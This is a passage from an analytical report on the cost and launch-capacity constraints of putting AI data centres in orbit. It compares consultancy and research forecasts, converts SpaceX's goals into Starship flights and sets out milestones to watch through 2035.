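The extra cost of orbit in BCG's estimate comes largely from chips. GPUs account for about half of the orbital total, at $330–375 million per megawatt over 20 years. That is more than BCG's whole total for the ground, including GPUs. BCG must therefore assume that an orbital operator buys many more chips than one on the ground, probably because when a satellite fails, its working chips are lost too.

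BCG expects computing in orbit to cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if launch costs fall by 67%, satellite weight halves and 30% of satellites fail. If only 10% fail, the ratio drops to 1.5. With the full savings from Starship, larger satellites and a 5% failure rate, it drops to 1.1.

*Orbital AI Data Centers* gives a central estimate that computing in orbit will cost 1.7 times as much as on the ground in 2035. It ranks its assumptions by how much this ratio changes between each one's best and worst values. The satellite's effective life, after allowing for failures and deployment delays, changes the ratio by about 1.1, the satellite's price by 0.9, the launch price by 0.5 and the orbital cost of capital by 0.4. Nobody has operating data for the first two, so a precise forecast of when orbit becomes cheaper deserves little trust.

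Varma argues in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow* that the case for orbit depends mainly on how slowly chips improve. A simple example that ignores interest supports him. It assumes that a satellite and its launch cost as much as a building, $12 billion per gigawatt. If better chips make the old ones uneconomic after three years, computing in orbit costs 25% more per year than on the ground, because the operator has to write off the satellite too. If the chips stay useful for seven years and the satellite lasts as long, the difference is only 5%.

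If the satellite wears out before its chips, longer-lived chips instead favour the ground, where the owner can keep using them. *Orbital AI Data Centers* finds this effect.

Assumptions about lifetime also explain much of the disagreement over when computing in orbit will cost the same as on the ground. Nishball and colleagues expect it to cost about 30% more in orbit in the early 2030s and the same by about 2040. They assume that robots will extend the life of orbital facilities from five years to ten from 2032, and that the cost of capital for these facilities will fall to the level on the ground within about ten years. *Orbital AI Data Centers* keeps the satellite's life constant, and its central estimate of the cost in orbit in 2040 is still 1.5 times the cost on the ground.

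### Is a faster start worth paying for?

The main counterargument to all these figures is that computing in orbit doesn't have to be cheaper if it can start sooner. A company earns nothing from chips it can't power. Patrick Bowen, chief executive of the chip start-up Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX "just needs to be faster", because waits for generators are approaching ten years.

At 2026 costs, starting sooner in orbit doesn't help, because the operator would lose money. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a large AI cloud contract brings in $12–13 million a year per megawatt. At their orbital cost of $8.64 per GPU-hour, owning and running a megawatt of B300s costs about $40 million a year.

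The argument is stronger if launches are cheap. Nishball and colleagues estimate that starting up 200 MW six months early is worth $400–500 million, or $4–5 million per megawatt per year if the value rises in proportion to time. Dividing the extra cost of orbit per megawatt by the midpoint, $4.5 million, gives the number of years earlier that an orbital data centre would have to start up to recover that cost.

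For orbit, Harper's figures give $16.3 million per megawatt at a launch price of $200 per kilogram. On the ground, five years of use should bear a third of the cost of a building that lasts 15 years, plus the electricity. With Epoch AI's building cost, the calculation is:

Ground: $12 million ÷ 3 + $3.2 million for electricity = $7.2 million per megawatt

Extra cost of orbit: $16.3 million − $7.2 million = $9.1 million

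Head start needed: $9.1 million ÷ $4.5 million per year = about two years

The comparison should also include the fastest option on the ground, which is usually a private gas plant. Nishball and colleagues estimate that facilities with their own generation cost $15–20 million per megawatt and that their electricity costs $110–170 per megawatt-hour. The table uses the top of both ranges. It may count the generators twice, which would favour orbit.

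| Launch price per kg | Ground alternative | Extra cost of orbit per MW | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Grid power | $9.1 million | 2 years |
| $200 | Private gas plant | $2.8 million | 8 months |
| $1,500 | Grid power | $63 million | 14 years |
| $1,500 | Private gas plant | $57 million | 13 years |

The figures leave out interest and spare chips. Nishball and colleagues allow for 15 percentage points more spare GPUs in orbit than on the ground. At Epoch AI's price for servers and networking, the extra spares would cost about $3.9 million per megawatt and add ten months to every row.

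At a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, a data centre in orbit would need a head start over one on the ground of more than twice the life of the satellite to make up for its higher cost. At $200 per kilogram, it would need a head start of between about a year and a half and three years, including the spare chips. Some waits for a grid connection are longer than that, so speed could justify orbit for a company that has no faster site on the ground.

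A head start is worth this much only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. If chip production limits growth more than power does, as Nishball and colleagues expect for the next few years, the chips on a satellite could have started running just as soon on the ground. They also model a scenario in which new capacity on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. In that scenario, computing in orbit costs nearly the same as on the ground by the early 2030s, and companies put chips in orbit because they have nowhere else to put them.

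The timing also weakens the argument for computing in orbit. Power is short now, while launches cost at least $1,500 per kilogram, and Google's researchers don't expect the price to fall to $200 until around the mid-2030s. By then utilities will have had about ten years to build the power lines and plants that are delayed today.

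## How to forecast the share of computing in orbit

The amount that rockets can lift limits how much computing a company can put in orbit, even if it has a good reason to pay for it. Most public forecasts give a date or a number of gigawatts. Converting them into tonnes of satellite and rocket flights makes them easier to check, because outsiders can count these.

### From gigawatts to flights

Musk's goal of launching 100 GW a year, at 100 kW of computing per tonne, converts as follows if each flight carries 100 tonnes:

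100 GW ÷ 100 kW per tonne = 1,000,000 tonnes

1,000,000 tonnes ÷ 100 tonnes per flight = 10,000 flights

That is one launch every 53 minutes. SpaceX is aiming for the same 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*

At the 40 kW per tonne that SpaceX's filing implies for AI1, the same 100 GW would need 25,000 flights. Figures from two consulting firms imply similar power per tonne. BCG puts the launch cost of 1 GW at about $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies 20,000 tonnes, or 50 kW per tonne. Bain's figure of 1,000 Falcon 9 launches per gigawatt implies 43 kW per tonne.

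SpaceX carries most of the mass launched worldwide, so its flights give a rough idea of the total. It flew 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, according to Forethought. A full load of 29 Starlink satellites weighs about 17 tonnes, so those flights carried perhaps 2,800 tonnes at most. With everyone else's launches, the world total was probably around 3,000 tonnes. Musk's goal is more than 300 times that. The total for 2026 is probably similar. SpaceX flew its 50th Starlink mission of the year on 30 May, according to a news list beside Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026), a pace of about 120 a year.

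The same conversion works for Starmind's licence deadlines. At 120 kW per satellite, the 100,000 satellites due in November 2035 would have 12 GW, the 500,000 due in 2038 would have 60 GW, and the million due in 2040 would have 120 GW. The table gives the average launch rate over the five years before each of the 2035 and 2040 deadlines, because satellites launched earlier would have worn out.

| Goal | Tonnes a year | Flights a year at 100 tonnes | Computing launched a year |
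|---|---|---|---|
| All Starship flights approved or cleared today | 14,500 | 145 | 0.6 GW |
| Starmind's 2035 deadline | 60,000 | 600 | 2.4 GW |
| Starmind's 2040 deadline | 600,000 | 6,000 | 24 GW |
| Musk's goal at 100 kW per tonne | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 GW |
| Musk's goal at 40 kW per tonne | 2,500,000 | 25,000 | 100 GW |

With 145 flights a year, Starmind would stop growing at about 24,000 satellites, or 2.9 GW, because SpaceX would then need every flight to replace worn-out satellites. Doubling the payload to 200 tonnes would raise the limit to 48,000, still less than half the number the licence requires in 2035.

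Musk's goal doesn't fit the licence either. Meeting it with 120 kW satellites would mean launching 833,000 a year, which would reach the licence's limit of one million in about 14 months. SpaceX would need much more powerful satellites or permission to launch more than a million.

### Starship in December 2026

Starship flew four times in 2026. The flights on 22 May and 24 July did not reach orbit. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) describes the July flight. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September and did so again on 13 November, releasing 26 Starlink V3 satellites each time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). At van Berkel's figure of 2 tonnes per satellite, each of these two flights carried about 52 tonnes. They were test flights, so the rocket can probably lift more, but the 100 tonnes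 used above is still an assumption.

On 14 November the launch tower caught Starship's upper stage, called the ship, for the first time. SpaceX had planned to catch the booster too, but a low-fuel alarm diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has caught boosters on three flights and reflown boosters twice, but has never reflown a ship. Greenwood (2026) points out in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that SpaceX still has to check the ship's heat shield and engines before the catch counts as evidence that the ship can be reused.

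The time a ship needs between flights determines how many ships SpaceX must own:

Ships needed = flights a year × days between flights ÷ 365

To make 10,000 flights a year, SpaceX would need about 27 ships that fly every day, or 164 that fly every six days. It would need 247 ships at its shortest turnaround so far, which is nine days with a Falcon booster.

*SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk told investors in August that Starship would probably fly at least once a day within a year. The four flights of 2026 were 58 days apart on average, and current approvals would allow only one every two and a half days. SpaceX also said in August that it hoped to launch and catch the next Starship that month, but the launch was about a month late and the catch came in mid-November.

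SpaceX is planning a longer ship, Starship V4, with over 60% more propellant (Wall, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship, already the largest rocket on Earth*). Forethought reports that SpaceX is targeting 200 tonnes for the eventual version, which would halve the number of flights in the table.

No other rocket could replace Starship soon. Canales reports that the next flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn has been delayed until January and that Vulcan, an American rocket booked to launch much of Amazon's satellite network, has been out of service since a failure on 15 November. Forethought estimates that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind.

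### The 1% bet

Fernholz (2026), in the TechCrunch article *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, mentions a bet between the executives who run computing at xAI and Anthropic. The xAI executive reportedly wagered that 1% of the world's compute would be in orbit by 2028. The article gives neither the original report nor the terms of the bet, so "by 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and "compute" could mean computing power or electrical power, for AI alone or for all data centres.

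The table measures AI hardware by its IT power. The AI chips now running need about 36 GW, and the forecasts for 2027 suggest that companies will add 25 to 50 GW a year.

| Deadline | World total | 1% of it | Satellites of 120 kW | Flights at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 61–86 GW | 0.6–0.9 GW | 5,100–7,200 | 150–215 |
| End of 2028 | 86–136 GW | 0.9–1.4 GW | 7,200–11,300 | 215–340 |

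If the forecast is about computing power, newer chips slightly reduce the number of satellites needed. With the efficiency Epoch AI expects in 2028, each satellite would have about 300 H100e, and 1% of the world total at the end of that year would take 5,500 to 9,700 satellites.

SpaceX could just about carry enough satellites in two years if it flew at the approved maximum of 145 flights a year from January and used nearly every flight for Starmind. But it doesn't expect to launch the first Starmind satellites until some time in 2027, according to Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. If each flight carried 52 tonnes, it would need 410 to 650 flights. It would also have to build several thousand satellites a year of a type it has never flown. In 2025 it launched about 2,500 Starlinks, each about a fifth as heavy. A reasonable estimate is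 that xAI's side has a 1 or 2% chance of winning.

### What the forecasters expect

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | October 2025 and February 2026 | Orbit becomes the cheapest place for AI between October 2027 and February 2029 | Very cheap launches |
| Forethought | May 2026 | No meaningful share before 2030, then possibly much or most of new capacity during the 2030s | Launch at or below about $100 per kg, at least 35 times as many approved launches, chips that fail no faster than on the ground, no transformative AI |
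| Bain | 2026 | Growth from the early 2030s, with costs favouring orbit by the mid-2030s | Launch at $50–100 per kg, lighter satellites, worse delays on the ground |
| BCG | 2026 | 10–15% of the AI data-centre market by 2040, at about 1.5 times the cost on the ground | Customers willing to pay the premium |
| Canales | December 2026 | A pilot fleet at most | Launch capacity, cooling and chip life as they stand today |

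Forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Musk's forecast is about cost, Forethought's is about new capacity and BCG's is about revenue. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches 4 GW during 2031, which Forethought calls a negligible fraction. But if companies worldwide add 25 to 50 GW that year, the 4 GW would be 8–16% of new capacity and about 2% of all capacity in operation.

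If customers paid 1.5 times as much for computing in orbit, BCG's forecast of 10–15% of revenue would equal about 7–11% of computing. The largest market in the forecast is inference that doesn't need a quick answer, which BCG expects to be 40–45% of the AI data-centre market by 2030. But this work is also easy to send to a distant ground site with cheap power. BCG explains why customers would pay more for orbit only in two smaller markets, sovereign data (data that a government wants kept out of other countries) and data from satellites.

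Forethought's forecast of a majority in orbit would also require many more flights than are approved today. Launching half of 25 to 50 GW a year, at 40 kW per tonne and 150 tonnes per flight, would take 2,100 to 4,200 flights a year, or 14 to 29 times the approved number.

### Who has a stake in the answer

SpaceX has the most to gain, since it would build and launch the satellites. Musk made both forecasts in the table in the months before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Google owns a significant part of SpaceX, has invested in Starcloud and runs Project Suncatcher.

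Several prominent sceptics sell or depend on ground-based computing. The head of Amazon's cloud business called orbital data centres "just not economical", Fernholz reports, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has criticised Starmind. Bain and BCG advise companies that might invest in data centres on the ground or in orbit. Forethought sells no hardware, but its faster scenario relies on SpaceX's targets.

SpaceX's spending plans are better evidence about the next two years than opinions are. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that more than half of SpaceX's revenue comes from renting out computing power, all of it on the ground so far. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* gives a target of 10 GW, as much computing hardware as 83,000 AI1 satellites would carry. Musk has also said that Anthropic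 might want another 10 GW from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

Other companies may never get the low launch prices that the forecasts assume. Fernholz cites economists at the consultancy Rational Futures, who argue that SpaceX will not charge much less than its best competitor. In his example, a New Glenn launch costs $70 million, or about $1,560 per kilogram for a 45-tonne payload. At that price, computing in orbit would cost other companies several times as much as computing on the ground, so most orbital data centres would probably belong to SpaceX.

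### Multiplying the uncertainties

The share of AI computing in orbit at the end of 2030 can be estimated by multiplying a few inputs:

Computing in orbit = flights × share of flights for computing × tonnes per flight × kW per tonne × share still working

Share in orbit = computing in orbit ÷ world total

The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence so far. The last column shows the result of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values.

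| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case | Share in orbit if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship flights, 2027–2030 | 150 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.09–2.3% |
| Flights that carry computing satellites | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.10–0.58% |
| Tonnes per flight | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0.15–0.44% |
| kW per tonne | 23 | 40 | 70 | 0.17–0.51% |
| World AI capacity, end of 2030 | 236 GW | 186 GW | 136 GW | 0.23–0.40% |
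| Hardware still working | 80% | 90% | 95% | 0.26–0.31% |
| **Computing in orbit** | 14 MW | 540 MW | 24 GW | |
| **Share in orbit** | 0.006% | 0.3% | 18% | |

The number of flights matters most by far. The middle case assumes 25 flights in 2027, 75 in 2028, 150 in 2029 and 250 in 2030. That is probably generous, because Falcon took five years to go from about 25 launches a year to 165. Many flights will also carry other payloads, such as the 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites that SpaceX plans.

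The high result is 3,000 times the low one, but both are unlikely because every input would have to be at its extreme at once. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the inputs vary independently, the ranges can be combined by adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root. This gives an 80% range of about 0.04% to 3% for the share in orbit.

That range is too narrow, because the inputs are not independent. If SpaceX learns to refly ships quickly, it will fly more often, have more flights to spare for computing and probably carry more on each. If those three inputs always moved together, the range would widen to about 0.01% to 7.5%. A power shortage on the ground would also raise the share, by making the world total smaller and orbit more attractive. But cheap launches may slightly reduce the computing carried per tonne, since SpaceX would have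 less reason to make its satellites light.

The best forecast is that less than 1% of computing will be in orbit in 2030, though a few percent is possible. Forecasting later years is harder. If companies keep adding 25 to 50 GW a year and SpaceX meets its licence deadlines exactly, Starmind would have 2.5–4.6% of the world's AI computing in 2035 and 16–31% in 2040. The 2040 figure is higher than BCG's forecast for the whole orbital market.

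### Chips limit both routes

Accelerators sent to orbit can't be used in data centres on the ground. At the efficiency expected in 2028, Musk's 100 GW a year would take 250 million H100e, nearly ten times what chip makers sold in the year to September 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach that level in early 2029, and even then every chip sold would have to go to orbit.

In Forethought's fast scenario, up to 100 GW of computing is in orbit by the end of 2030. That would take all the chips made from 2027 to 2030 if production is enough for 25 GW a year, or half of them at 50 GW a year. Forethought expects that chip production, rather than launches, will probably limit orbital computing once Starship flies often.

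Data centres in orbit add to the world's computing only when their chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity. A forecast that orbit will hold a large share of computing therefore assumes plentiful chips, cheap launches and a lasting power shortage on the ground, all in the same years.

### Events that should change the forecast

| When | What to watch | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
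| Early 2027 | The caught ship flies again. Musk has said this could happen within weeks, according to Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* | A second flight by March supports the middle case. No reflight by the end of the year points to the low one |
| January 2027 | First Starship launch from Kennedy Space Center in Florida, the target in Aviation Week's *SpaceX Targets First Starship Flight From KSC In January* | A delay of a few months matters little, but a delay of a year would limit the number of flights |
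| June 2027 | Starship flights since January | Ten or more would fit the middle case, and fewer than five the low one |
| August 2027 | Musk's date for one flight a day | Even one a week would be well above the middle case |
| During 2027 | First Starmind satellites and Google's two prototypes | Months of steady work at 100 kW or more would settle much of the doubt about cooling |
| By 2029 | Approval for more than 145 flights a year | Without it, the middle case is out of reach |
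| October 2028 to February 2029 | Musk's dates for the lowest cost | An outside customer paying less for orbital computing than for the same chips on the ground would confirm the claim |
| End of 2028 | Number of computing satellites in orbit, from SpaceX's reports to the FCC | About 7,000 would be needed to win the bet |
| November 2035 | Starmind's second licence deadline | 100,000 working satellites would mean about 12 GW |

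Bain considers a sustained slowdown in data centre construction on the ground the strongest sign of demand for data centres in orbit. The best measure would be the number of chips that their owners have bought but can't switch on for lack of power. If that number grows through 2027 and 2028, the forecast for orbit should rise even if Starship is late. If SpaceX gets close to its 10 GW target on the ground, one of the main reasons for going to orbit weakens.

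Cost estimates are another useful sign, and in 2026 the best-known one became less favourable to orbit. Fernholz reported in February that McCalip's calculator gave a cost of $42.4 billion for a gigawatt in orbit. By July its estimate was $51.1 billion.
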